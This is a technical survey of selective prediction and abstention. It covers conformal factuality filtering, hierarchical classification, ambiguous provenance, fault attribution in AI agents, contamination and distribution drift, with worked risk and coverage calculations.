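*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026, preprint) reports results for two language models on 60 questions that people had typed into Google. Evidence supported 86.4% of the claims made by Llama 3.1 8B and 76.4% of those made by GPT-6 Luna. But the models were nearly equal in the share of answers with every claim supported, at 64.8% for Llama and 65.3% for GPT-6 Luna, a difference of less than one question. Each model judged its own claims, so the comparison may partly reflect how strict each one was.

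Testers should choose the loss before they see any results. Under a 10% risk cap, F fails under the strictest loss and passes under the others, so a developer who chooses the loss afterwards gets several chances to pass. A threshold calibrated for one loss also has no risk guarantee under another. The right loss depends on the use, since one wrong dose can make a whole prescription dangerous but one poor suggestion in a reading list does little harm.

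Counting the wrong parts is sometimes a poor compromise. If an organ fills 1% of a scan, a system that marks nothing labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Requiring every pixel to be right would be no better, since almost every outline would fail. For such tasks, Traub and colleagues point to the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A system that marks nothing scores zero. Graded losses, such as one based on the Dice score, need bounds for general losses because the binomial bound applies only to right-or-wrong scoring.

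### Dropping unsupported claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes conformal factuality, a method that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answer. The model splits its answer into separate claims. The system then scores each claim, removes those below a threshold, and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

To set the threshold, people check the claims in n calibration answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. They sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If a new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the probability that all its remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 95%, the position is 30, so the system uses the strictest of the 30 thresholds.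 Any target above 30/31, or about 96.8%, would require it to delete every claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 short biographies written by GPT-4 and checked the claims by hand. About a quarter contained no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The measured share had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, partly because each test half had only 25 biographies. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in conformal risk control.

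An answer counts as wholly true if all its claims have been removed, so coverage requires two numbers: the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the average share of claims kept. The guarantee doesn't apply to either number. Rehman and Yeh report both for GPT-6 Luna on the Google questions. The fourth column is calculated from their results.

| Target | Answers with a claim left | Claims kept | All answers fully supported, counting empty ones | Non-empty answers fully supported |
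|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 83% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 98% | 89% |

The system meets all of its targets if empty answers count as successes, and none of them otherwise. The method limits generalised risk, the share of all questions whose answers contain a false claim. At the 95% target, only 17% of answers are non-empty, so selective risk could be as high as 0.05/0.17, or 29%, though the measured selective risk was 11%.

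The claims that remain after filtering may not answer the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures whether the filtered text contains enough correct information to work out the answer. In a calculation, the remaining steps may not form an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the original factuality condition applies to each retained claim separately, so the system can delete the second step and keep a true third step.

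Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a graded version, which guarantees that at least a chosen fraction of the retained claims is true. They found little benefit from it.

### Retreating to a broader class

A classifier can also give a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a network assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. An ordinary abstaining classifier would probably refuse the case, but a hierarchical one can answer "malignant" with 99% confidence.

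The method needs a tree of classes, with exact classes at the ends of the branches and a root that contains them all. The system starts at the most probable exact class and climbs towards the root until the total probability of the exact classes contained in the current node reaches the threshold. An answer is right if it contains the true class, so climbing never makes a right answer wrong. Answering with the root amounts to abstaining.

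If an answer contains k of K exact classes, its coverage is:

1 − log k / log K

An exact answer has a coverage of 1 and the root has a coverage of 0. With 1,000 classes, an answer that narrows the choice to ten has a coverage of 2/3. The system's coverage is the average over all cases, so it no longer shows how many cases got an answer. A coverage of 0.8 could mean exact answers to 80% of cases and refusals for the rest, or answers to all cases that each narrow the choice to about four classes. The formula also doesn't account for what the classes are, so separating malignant from benign tumours adds no more coverage than an equally fine distinction that doesn't affect treatment.

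Goren and colleagues find the lowest safe threshold for each calibration case and choose the overall threshold from these, much as in conformal factuality. They guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, accuracy is within a margin ε of the target. With 5,000 calibration cases, a 95% target and 90% confidence, ε is about half a percentage point. But this accuracy includes root answers, which are always right, so the guarantee does not require the answers to be specific. If the tree has only exact classes and a root, their measure of coverage is ordinary coverage and their measure of risk is the generalised risk.

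The method was tested on 1,115 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Answering doubtful cases with a broader class, instead of refusing them, reduced the area under the hierarchical risk–coverage curve by an average of 15%. With a target accuracy of 95%, coverage averaged 0.76 and accuracy was on average 0.02 percentage points from the target. Raising the target to 99% reduced coverage to 0.40.

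A broader answer is useful only if the system gives it in the right cases. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that a confidence threshold often made a classifier stop at too broad a class, because the probability was split among similar classes. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of the bird photographs whose species the volunteers could not settle, so it could often have given a correct broader answer. But its confidence was no better than chance at separating these photographs from identifiable ones, so a confidence threshold would not reliably select the photographs that need a broader answer.

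### Rejecting some labels or pixels

A system that gives several labels to one input, or a label to every pixel of an image, can answer for some labels or pixels and abstain on the others. Coverage is then the share of them it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Pooling results across all labels can make a useless system look good. Suppose a system checks X-rays for ten conditions, and each patient has exactly one of them. If it correctly answers "absent" for the nine conditions a patient doesn't have and abstains on the one they do have, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is zero, but it never detects a disease. Reporting coverage separately for present and absent conditions would reveal this. Similarly, a system that outlines tumours could answer for 97% of pixels and abstain only on a thin band around each tumour, but a surgeon may need that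 band.

A guarantee's scope depends on whether it counts whole cases or their parts. Pixels in the same image tend to be wrong together, so 100 images of a million pixels each do not provide 100 million independent cases. A safer method calculates one loss per image, such as the share of accepted pixels that are wrong, and bounds the average over images, though individual images or regions can exceed that bound. On Gurram's receipts, a guarantee per receipt allowed only about a third of the coverage of one that treated every extracted value as independent.

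### Degraded cases and failed runs

Test sets often leave out degraded inputs, and testers sometimes drop runs that crashed or returned output in an invalid format. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests:

| Requests | Number | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 720 | 18 | 80% | 2.5% |
| Degraded | 60 | 30 | 12 | 50% | 40% |
| Crashed or invalid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
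| All | 1,000 | 750 | 30 | 75% | 4.0% |

Testing only on clean requests overstates coverage by five percentage points and understates selective risk by more than a third. It also gives the share of requests answered correctly as 78% instead of 72%.

Dropping only the 40 failed runs would raise coverage to 78% and leave selective risk at 4.0%, if nobody receives an answer from a failed run. But if other software treats an empty field as "no disease", the failed run has produced an answer. If this happened in 10 of the 40 runs and all 10 patients were ill, the system would have made 40 errors in 760 answers, a selective risk of 5.3%. A crash that produces no answer counts as an abstention, but testers should report it separately, because a crashed system may not pass the case to a person. Testers who rerun failed cases should allow only as many attempts as the system will have in use.

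Published tests leave out such cases for understandable reasons, but this narrows the population to which their results apply. Rehman and Yeh included only questions for which they could extract evidence from Wikipedia, and allowed a limited number of retries when Llama's output was malformed. Their unfiltered systems have 100% coverage because they counted only answers that the model had successfully split into claims. Chen and colleagues assumed that the search always finds sufficient material, which excludes retrieval failures. The three older bird datasets that Lawrence and colleagues compare with their own contain no photographs marked as unidentifiable. Even *RealBirdID* began with an automatic quality check, which probably removed many of the worst photographs.

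Leaving degraded cases out of the calibration set can also break a guarantee. Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, but only a tenth of those in calibration answers. The share of outputs without false claims fell far below the target. Using the same proportion in both sets brought that share back to the target, but many more outputs were empty. Natural errors may be easier or harder to filter than planted ones, so the size of the loss in real use could differ.

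## Ambiguous provenance

A case has ambiguous provenance when the available evidence is not enough to determine where it came from. Sometimes the origin is what the classifier has to predict, such as who wrote a letter, and some errors are unavoidable because the evidence fits several people. Sometimes a test item's records are missing, so nobody can say whether it belongs to the classifier's intended domain, which leaves the measured risk uncertain. An item with an unknown history could also be a copy of a training case or of another test item, and undetected copies can make a risk–coverage curve look better than it should.

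### Observational equivalence

Two cases are observationally equivalent for a classifier if they have different origins but give it the same input. Both get the same confidence score, so the classifier either answers both or abstains on both. If it answers, it gives the same origin for both, and at least one answer is wrong. Choosing the origin at random does not reduce the expected number of errors below one.

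If balanced pairs like this make up a share q of the accepted cases, selective risk is at least q/2. When q is 10%, the risk is at least 5% even if the system makes no other errors. The limit is lower if one origin is more common. If 90% of the cases that look alike come from the same origin, always naming that origin gives an error rate of 10% on them. With k equally common origins, the lowest possible error rate on them is 1 − 1/k.

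Evidence that distinguishes the origins can reduce these errors, but a better model or more training data cannot. For example, companies sometimes release a language model under a code name, and customers may want to know who made it. One clue is the tokenizer, the part of a model that divides text into units called tokens. If two models share a tokenizer, the token counts they report for any given text should differ by a constant amount, which reflects the hidden instructions added to each. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) used this clue to compare an anonymous model called Ox Alpha with known models. On three short prompts, five candidates seemed to match it to within two tokens. Longer texts ruled out three of them, leaving GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

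Those two models share a tokenizer, so token counts could not distinguish them. Xi instead used the models' published settings, which pointed to GLM-5.3, and an official announcement later confirmed this. The method can return "cannot attribute" when the evidence is insufficient. Only one model has gone through the full procedure and then had its identity confirmed, so the method's error rate is unknown.

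### Scoring a lucky guess

A classifier that names an origin for two equivalent cases may be right about one of them by luck. Half of such answers are wrong if we score by outcome, but all of them count as errors if we score by evidence, because nothing in the input favoured one origin over the other. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 cases, including 100 from equivalent pairs. It gets half of those 100 right and makes 9 errors on the other 900. Its error rate is 5.9% (59/1,000) by outcome and 10.9% (109/1,000) by evidence.

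The argument for scoring by outcome is that a lucky answer does no direct harm, but the measured risk then depends on the mix of origins in the test set. If 90 of the 100 ambiguous cases came from origin A and 10 from origin B, a classifier that always answered A would have a risk of 1.9%. If the mix were reversed, its risk would be 9.9%. Scoring by evidence avoids this dependence, but it requires someone to know which cases are ambiguous, and it does not estimate how often users will receive a wrong answer. Selective risk measures outcomes, so the share of unsupported answers is best reported separately, next to the curve.

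Forensic scientists also disagree about how to score abstentions. An examiner who compares two fired cartridge cases to see whether they came from the same gun may call the result "inconclusive". *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight papers on the question. Some researchers would count the response as an error if the evidence was good enough for a decision. Others regard it as neither right nor wrong, because it makes no claim about the source. In practice, studies almost always count it as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022).

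The way inconclusive results are counted can greatly change the error rate. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners made 1,811 comparisons and called 382 of them (21.1%) inconclusive. Their error rates were below 1%, but counting the inconclusive results as errors would raise the overall rate above 21%. Examiners also reached a decision on 93.5% of the pairs from the same gun but only 64.1% of those from different guns, a difference that neither error rate shows. Swofford and colleagues favour reporting the rate of each response separately for each true state. For an abstaining classifier, this means reporting coverage and errors for each origin.

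### Tracing faults in AI agents

*TelemetrySuffBench*, a preprint by Zhu and Pu (2026), tested language models on finding the origin of a failure in an AI agent, a system that uses language models to carry out a task in several steps. An agent's log, or telemetry, may show clearly that a task failed without showing which step caused the failure. The test cases were designed to be observationally equivalent, meaning that the available observations could not distinguish them.

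Each agent had to update a particular ticket, document or order. Zhu and Pu planted a fault by making one of nine components choose a valid reference to the wrong record. Some steps later, the system looked up the reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check reported the mismatch. They built 108 matched pairs of failed runs and added 96 runs without a fault. The two runs in each pair had the same task, symptom and outcome, but the fault started at a different component.

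With the complete log, all five language models tested detected failures with an F1 between 99.3% and 100%, and named the exact step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of the failed runs. Zhu and Pu then gave them three kinds of reduced log, two of them based on OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are standards for logging what software does. Detection F1 was still at least 99.5%, but the models named the correct origin in at most 0.5% of failed runs. The reduced logs still showed that a run had failed, but did not connect the failure to the original decision. In about 98% to 99% of cases, the models instead named the step that updated the wrong record.

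Removing only the content of each component's decisions made the two logs in every pair identical, and origin accuracy fell to zero for all five models. In 98.1% of answers, the models named the later step that looked up the reference, which was never the origin. Identical logs alone would not have reduced accuracy to zero, because a model that named one of the two true origins would have been right about one run in the pair. By contrast, removing tool inputs and state changes from the complete log left accuracy the same or higher for four of the five models, possibly because those details draw attention to later steps.

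To test abstention, Zhu and Pu told the models to report insufficient evidence unless the log identified a single origin. They used 72 of the pairs. Some versions of the logs identified the origin, and others were identical within each pair. When the identical logs contained little information, no model named an origin. The table gives the results for more detailed logs. The longer instruction asked the model to rule out alternative origins before answering.

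| Model | Ambiguous cases answered, direct instruction | Ambiguous cases answered, longer instruction | Answerable cases refused, direct instruction | Answerable cases refused, longer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

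Suppose a tenth of failed runs in real use were ambiguous in this way, with both origins equally common. If GPT-5.5 answered at the rates in the table, its coverage would be about 96% with the direct instruction and its selective risk at least 4.6%, even if it made no errors on the other runs. The longer instruction would reduce coverage to 87% and the minimum risk to 2.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the longer instruction prevented many unsupported answers but caused more unnecessary abstentions, so the model's share of correct responses, counting justified abstentions as correct, rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%. With the same instruction, that share fell by about 12 percentage points for DeepSeek and Qwen.

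Zhu and Pu count an answer to an ambiguous case as unsupported even if it matches the planted origin. This choice affects the results less than it could have, because with the longer instruction most of the unsupported answers named later steps and so didn't match the planted origin anyway. A larger limitation is that the faults were planted and almost all worked the same way, so abstention rates may differ for natural failures. The researchers also set the share of ambiguous cases, so it doesn't measure how common such cases are in practice.

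Zhu and Pu also tested the five models on 218 failures that nobody had planted, taken from existing agent systems. With the complete logs, the models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, and with the contents of the logs removed, they never found it. The logs came from the test set described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where experienced annotators often disagreed about where a failure originated. The annotators' first independent labels for the decisive step scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels do not show which cases were disputed.

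For *ReCast* (2026), three language models judged the origin of 1,496 failed runs. Their valid votes were unanimous on 766, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384 went to manual review, and every run ended up with a single origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same log may support several causal explanations. Annotators therefore need a "cannot be determined" label so that testers can report these cases separately. Disagreement between judges does not prove that the evidence is insufficient, since one judge may have missed something.

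### Abstentions scored against known ambiguity

A simulator can record how ambiguous each case is, so researchers can check whether a system abstains on the right ones. *CHASE*, a preprint by Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026), does this for a system that classifies, from two-dimensional video, whether a thin neck still connects two vesicles (tiny bubbles of membrane). The video may not show the neck, and separate vesicles can drift together as if connected.

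CHASE uses two predictors, one trained on connected vesicles and the other on separate ones. Each predicts the measurements in the next frame of the video. The system chooses the state whose predictor does better, and the gap between the two gives a confidence score. The simulator gives each video an ambiguity level between 0 and 1, and Jhawar and colleagues call a video ambiguous if the level is at least 0.75. They use two measures in addition to selective risk:

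- three-way accuracy is the share of all videos handled correctly, where an ambiguous video requires an abstention and any other video requires the right answer;
- abstain alignment is the share of abstentions that fall on ambiguous videos.

The table gives averages over ten simulated datasets at a target coverage of 80%.

| Method | Selective risk | Three-way accuracy | Abstain alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
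| Ordinary ensemble | 3.82% | 66.6% | 35.1% |
| Gap between the two predictors | 3.80% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary ensemble, abstention trained with ambiguity labels | 4.35% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| Two predictors, abstention trained with ambiguity labels | 4.58% | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The last two methods have similar selective risk, but ambiguous videos make up 35% of one method's abstentions and 63% of the other's. A risk–coverage curve cannot show this difference. The reported figures imply that about a quarter of the videos were ambiguous, so abstaining at random would give an alignment of about 25%, not far below the ordinary ensemble's.

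However, videos that the simulator labels ambiguous are not necessarily observationally equivalent. When the ordinary ensemble had to answer every video, it was right on 88.1% of the ambiguous ones, whereas on balanced equivalent pairs it could not have averaged more than 50%. Under three-way accuracy, each of those correct answers counts as a mistake, so the method with the highest three-way accuracy refuses many videos it would have classified correctly. Its selective risk is slightly higher than the ordinary ensemble's. It suits a user who wants a person to review every unclear video, but not one who wants the fewest wrong answers.

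Jhawar and colleagues also tried a version of CHASE on 11 real videos, using three-dimensional imaging to establish the true state. It answered eight, all correctly, and abstained on the only pair that had separated. The 95% confidence interval for its selective risk is 0 to 36.9%. Always answering "connected" would have been right on ten of the 11 videos. The researchers had looked at these videos while developing the method, so the evidence for CHASE comes almost entirely from simulation.

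### Identifying the model that wrote a text

Rewriting a text can also remove evidence of its origin. In the preprint *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. Other language models then rewrote the passages in four ways. A version of the classifier that could abstain produced a set of plausible sources, which could include a human author, and answered only when the set contained exactly one source. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

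| Text | Accuracy when always answering | Coverage with abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 94.7% | about 0.4% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 72.7% | about 0.6% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 5.8% | about 5% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 46.9% | 4.5% | about 7% |
| Rewritten in the style of company reports | 29.0% | 54.7% | about 75% |

Abstention worked reasonably well on the paraphrases, because the system declined to answer almost all of them. When the passages were in the style of company reports, it answered more than half and got about three quarters of those answers wrong. The conformal guarantee did not apply to these sets, because the rewritten passages were not exchangeable with the calibration passages.

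Another test by Armstrong shows that, despite the low accuracy, most of the rewritten passages still contained enough evidence to identify their source, at least when the same set-up produced the training and test rewrites. A classifier that uses short sequences of characters was right on 49.0% of the passages in the company style when it had trained only on original text. Training on all four kinds of rewriting raised this to 99.3%, and training on the three kinds other than the company style still gave 83.4%. Most of the passages were therefore hard but supported cases, in the terms used for X-rays above, so a classifier's failure cannot by itself establish that cases are observationally equivalent.

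Unknown sources that are closely related to a known one are also hard to reject. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) made five splits of 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unknown. The mean AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.896. But modified versions of known generators were the hardest to reject, and the system confidently attributed images from Midjourney 6 to a known generator when Midjourney 7 was in the training data. As with malware from unknown groups, average performance is a poor guide to performance on a particular new source.

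### Test items with an unknown source

When the records for some test items are missing, testers can report a range for the risk. Suppose a system for adult chest X-rays answers 1,000 films. The records for 900 of them are complete and show 20 wrong answers. For the other 100, nobody knows whether the patient was an adult or what the correct diagnosis was. If all 100 answers are right, selective risk is 20/1,000, or 2%. If all are wrong, it is 120/1,000, or 12%. Without further evidence or assumptions, the risk could be anywhere in between.

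Deleting the 100 films without records gives an error rate of 20/900, or 2.2%, close to the best case. This estimate would be accurate only if the system were wrong equally often on films with and without records, which is doubtful because the films without records may come from an older machine or another hospital. *An Apparent Paradox* (2019) reports that in several real datasets, labels were missing more often from cases that were hard to classify.

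Statisticians call the use of such ranges partial identification. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies it to classifiers whose training labels are missing for some cases. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but they need to be stated. For example, if the hospital can justify assuming that at most 20% of the unresolved answers are wrong, the upper limit falls from 12% to 4%.

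Tracing a random sample of the missing records is better than relying on an assumption. If the hospital traces 20 of the 100 unresolved films and finds four wrong answers, the binomial upper bound on the error rate for those 100 films is about 40% at 95% confidence. The 1,000 answers then contain at most about 60 errors, a risk of 6%.

These ranges describe the 1,000 answers in the test. A developer can bound the risk on future films by counting every unresolved answer as an error. The binomial bound for 120 errors in 1,000 answers is about 14%. A strict target allows few unresolved cases. With 773 answers, a developer can certify a risk below 1% only if there are no more than three errors, so three unresolved films would mean that no other answer could be wrong.

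Sometimes the right answer is known but the domain is not. Suppose doctors establish that 85 of the 100 unresolved answers are right and 15 are wrong, but cannot tell which patients were adults. The risk for adults is lowest if all the right answers were for adults and all the wrong ones for children, which gives 20/985, or 2.0%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 35/915, or 3.8%. Both the number of errors and the number of answers change, so holding the number of answers fixed would give the wrong range.

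Two systems can be ranked even when their risk ranges overlap. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 films, and on the 900 resolved films one makes 20 errors and the other 35. Their risks on all 1,000 films could then be anywhere from 2% to 12% and from 3.5% to 13.5%, respectively. But if they give the same answer on 90 of the 100 unresolved films, those 90 cannot affect the difference between them. The other ten could reduce the first system's lead of 15 errors by at most ten, so it has the lower risk on these 1,000 films.

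Deletion is most misleading when it removes the cases on which a system should have abstained. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested a system that answers business questions from a database, and the system gave 37 answers. All 24 answers to clear questions were right, but for the other 13 it should have asked the user for clarification instead of answering. Its selective risk was therefore zero on the clear questions and 35% on all 37. The developers had also trained a confidence model on clear questions only, so it never learned to assign low confidence to answers to unclear ones. The confidence model's AURC was 0.436, compared with 0.164 for the simple hand-written rule it was meant to improve on.

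Removing ambiguous items makes more sense in a controlled comparison of detectors. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) leaves out kinds of photograph that might or might not count as out of domain. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that some supposedly out-of-domain test photographs had familiar objects in the background. A model that correctly recognised one of these objects was penalised for accepting the photograph. But users will submit photographs like these, so a test that leaves them out cannot establish the risk in real use.

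### Duplicates and contamination

A test item that repeats a training case gives the system an unfair advantage, because the classifier may have memorised the answer. Its confidence is then likely to be high, so copies tend to appear at the low-coverage end of the curve. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test cases are copies, and the system answers them all correctly. It also answers 300 of the 600 new cases, with 15 errors. The measured coverage is 70% and selective risk is 15/700, or 2.1%. On the new cases alone, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 5%.

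Copies in the calibration set cause the same distortion and can also invalidate a guarantee. If the classifier makes fewer errors on the copies than on future cases, calibration will set the threshold too low. If the test set also contains copies, the threshold will appear to be correct.

Copies within the test set do not necessarily change the measured risk, but they make it look more certain than it is. Suppose 300 error-free answers consist of 100 different cases that each appear three times. Treated as independent, they would certify a risk below 1% at 95% confidence. The 100 separate cases support a bound of only 3.0%. Cases that are similar but not identical have a weaker effect. If each source supplies m cases and the correlation between errors from the same source is ρ, n cases contain roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

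effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 films from 100 patients, with ten films each and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 357.

Some widely used test sets contain copies of training data. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of each of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series such as heart traces. In 17 datasets, at least one test series was identical to a training series. Copies made up 37% of the test set in a power consumption dataset and 16% in a crop dataset. In another 24 datasets, the split did not separate sources in the way the task required, and 65 lacked the information needed to check whether the sources were separate.

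For language models, overlap between training and test data is called contamination, and outsiders often cannot check for it because they do not have the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately included six complete benchmarks in a model's training data, three times each. The model scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for one trained on a similar amount of clean data. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on one mathematics test but did not change on another. Accidental exposure may have a smaller effect, since the test questions here made up a large part of the training data.

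*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to select questions for comparing several models, with a statistical limit on contamination among those selected. A question counts as contaminated if any of the models trained on it. Removing contaminated questions makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. For example, if well-known questions are more likely to be contaminated, removing them leaves a test that over-represents obscure ones.

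### Keeping whole sources on one side of a split

The usual way to prevent overlap is to group cases by source before dividing the data. All films from one patient, for instance, should go into only one of the training, calibration and test sets. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of discarded data-center hardware, applies this rule to groups of near-identical images. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set, while the grouped split ensures that none do. Removing exact copies would not be enough, because two photographs of the same object can have different pixels.

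Separating the sources also keeps the test cases from indirectly influencing the threshold, a problem that *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns about. If the calibration set contains one film of a patient and the test set contains another, the threshold may suit that patient unusually well even though nobody looked at the test film.

The right grouping depends on what the system will encounter in use. A system that recognises hand movements in new people needs a test set of people missing from the training data. A system that identifies known people must be trained on recordings of them, so its test set should contain new recordings from separate sessions. The pigs in the title of Swelam and colleagues' paper come from a study of bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording, which would be impossible if whole pigs were held out. A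 classifier that names the language model behind a text needs one test on new texts from known models and another on texts from unknown models.

Labels such as "patient" or "study" may miss some shared sources. *bioLeak* (2026), software for finding this kind of overlap in biomedical data, found 21,435 pairs of near-identical samples in an analysis that held out whole studies. Many of the pairs probably came from patients who had taken part in more than one study. Testers therefore need to search the whole collection for near-duplicates before forming the groups.

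If an item's history remains unknown, testers can again report a range. In the example above, the system made 15 errors in 700 answers, and 400 of its right answers were on copies. If nobody knew whether those 400 items were copies, the selective risk on new cases could be from 2.1% (15 of 700), if all 400 were new, to 5% (15 of 300), if none were.

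## Drift after calibration

Developers usually choose a threshold once and keep it for months or years. During that time, a hospital may buy a new scanner, an illness may become more common, or doctors may adopt a new definition of a disease. The calibration cases are then no longer exchangeable with new cases, and a risk bound computed from them no longer applies, however many there were.

### Three kinds of drift

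Drift in the inputs, or "covariate shift", changes how common some kinds of evidence are but not the probability of each answer given the evidence. For instance, a clinic that starts to treat sicker patients may receive more blurred scans, although a scan of a given quality is as informative as before.

Under label shift, some classes become more or less common while the cases within each class look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but their symptoms are the usual ones.

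"Concept drift" means that the correct answer for the same evidence has changed. For example, if doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, a reading that used to count as normal may now count as high.

Several kinds of drift often occur together. When a disease becomes more common, a faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be a sign of it, so a change in class frequencies usually also changes how likely each class is given ambiguous evidence.

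| What changes | Coverage at a fixed threshold | Selective risk at a fixed threshold | What unlabelled cases can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | may rise, fall or stay level | may rise, fall or stay level | the change in the inputs |
| Class frequencies | may rise, fall or stay level | may rise, fall or stay level | often a change in how frequently the system gives each answer |
| Relation only | stays the same | may rise, fall or stay level | nothing |

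### The same threshold with a higher risk

Suppose 90% of the cases a system answers are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 10%. Its selective risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the answered cases later become half easy and half hard, the risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. The risk has almost tripled, although the classifier, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of case have not changed.

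When drift raises the risk, coverage may or may not change. Suppose the system answers 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the share of easy cases among all those received falls from 75% to 25%. The share of easy cases among those answered then falls from 90% to 50%, as in the example, and coverage falls from 75% to 45%, which anyone monitoring the system would notice. If the system instead answers 75% of both kinds, and the share of easy cases among those received falls from 90% to 50%, the risk rises by the same amount but coverage stays at 75%.

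The same can happen when class frequencies change. Suppose a system answers 75% of chest X-rays from patients with fluid around the lung and 75% of those from patients without it. It is wrong on 10% of the answered films that show fluid and on 1% of the others. If the share of patients with fluid rises from 10% to 50%, the risk again rises from 1.9% to 5.5% while coverage stays at 75%.

Here the change is visible in the system's answers. The system used to answer "fluid" in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1% = 9.9% of its answers, and now does so in 45.5%. We can calculate the new class frequency without new labels, as (0.455 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.5. This assumes that the films within each class look the same as before, so that the old error rates still apply.

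If only the relation between evidence and answer changes, the risk can rise without any change in the system's inputs or outputs, and detecting the rise requires new labels. Suppose a new definition of a disease reverses the right answer in 4% of the answered cases, all of which the system used to get right. The risk rises from 1.9% to 5.9%, but the inputs, scores, answers and coverage stay exactly the same.

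### Reweighting old calibration cases

If only the inputs have changed, old labelled cases can still be used to estimate the new risk. The method, called importance weighting, gives each old case a weight:

w(x) = frequency of inputs like x in the new population / frequency in the old one

With aᵢ equal to 1 for an answered case and 0 for an abstention, and ℓᵢ the loss, the estimate is:

selective risk in the new population ≈ Σ w(xᵢ)aᵢℓᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)aᵢ

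In the example of easy and hard cases, suppose the calibration set has 1,000 answered cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. To represent an equal mix of easy and hard cases, each easy case needs a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each hard case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the classifier makes 9 errors on the easy cases and 10 on the hard ones, the weighted errors add up to 5 + 50 = 55. The weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated risk is 55/1,000 = 5.5%.

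This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 new cases, because half of it rests on only 100 hard ones. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The squared weights add up to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. By this measure, the developer would need about 2,780 cases from the old population to match 1,000 from the new one.

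The figure of 360 is still too high, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores the fact that outcomes vary more among the hard cases than among the easy ones. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, the same as about 230 new cases would give. Labelling more hard cases would reduce the standard error far more than labelling more easy ones.

Importance weighting depends on three assumptions. The relation between input and answer must be the same in the old and new populations, because the method reuses old labels. Every kind of input in the new population must also occur in the old one. If the calibration set contains no children's X-rays, for example, no weighting can make it represent children. Finally, the developer must know the weights or estimate them well.

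A common way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which requires no labels for the new cases. But the estimate can miss changes within a group. Suppose half of the hard cases have an error rate of 2% and the other half 18%, for an average of 10%. If the new population is half easy cases, with an error rate of 1%, and half hard cases, all of the worse kind, the risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 18% = 9.5%. A developer who weights only by "easy" and "hard" would still use the 10% average for hard cases and estimate 5.5%.

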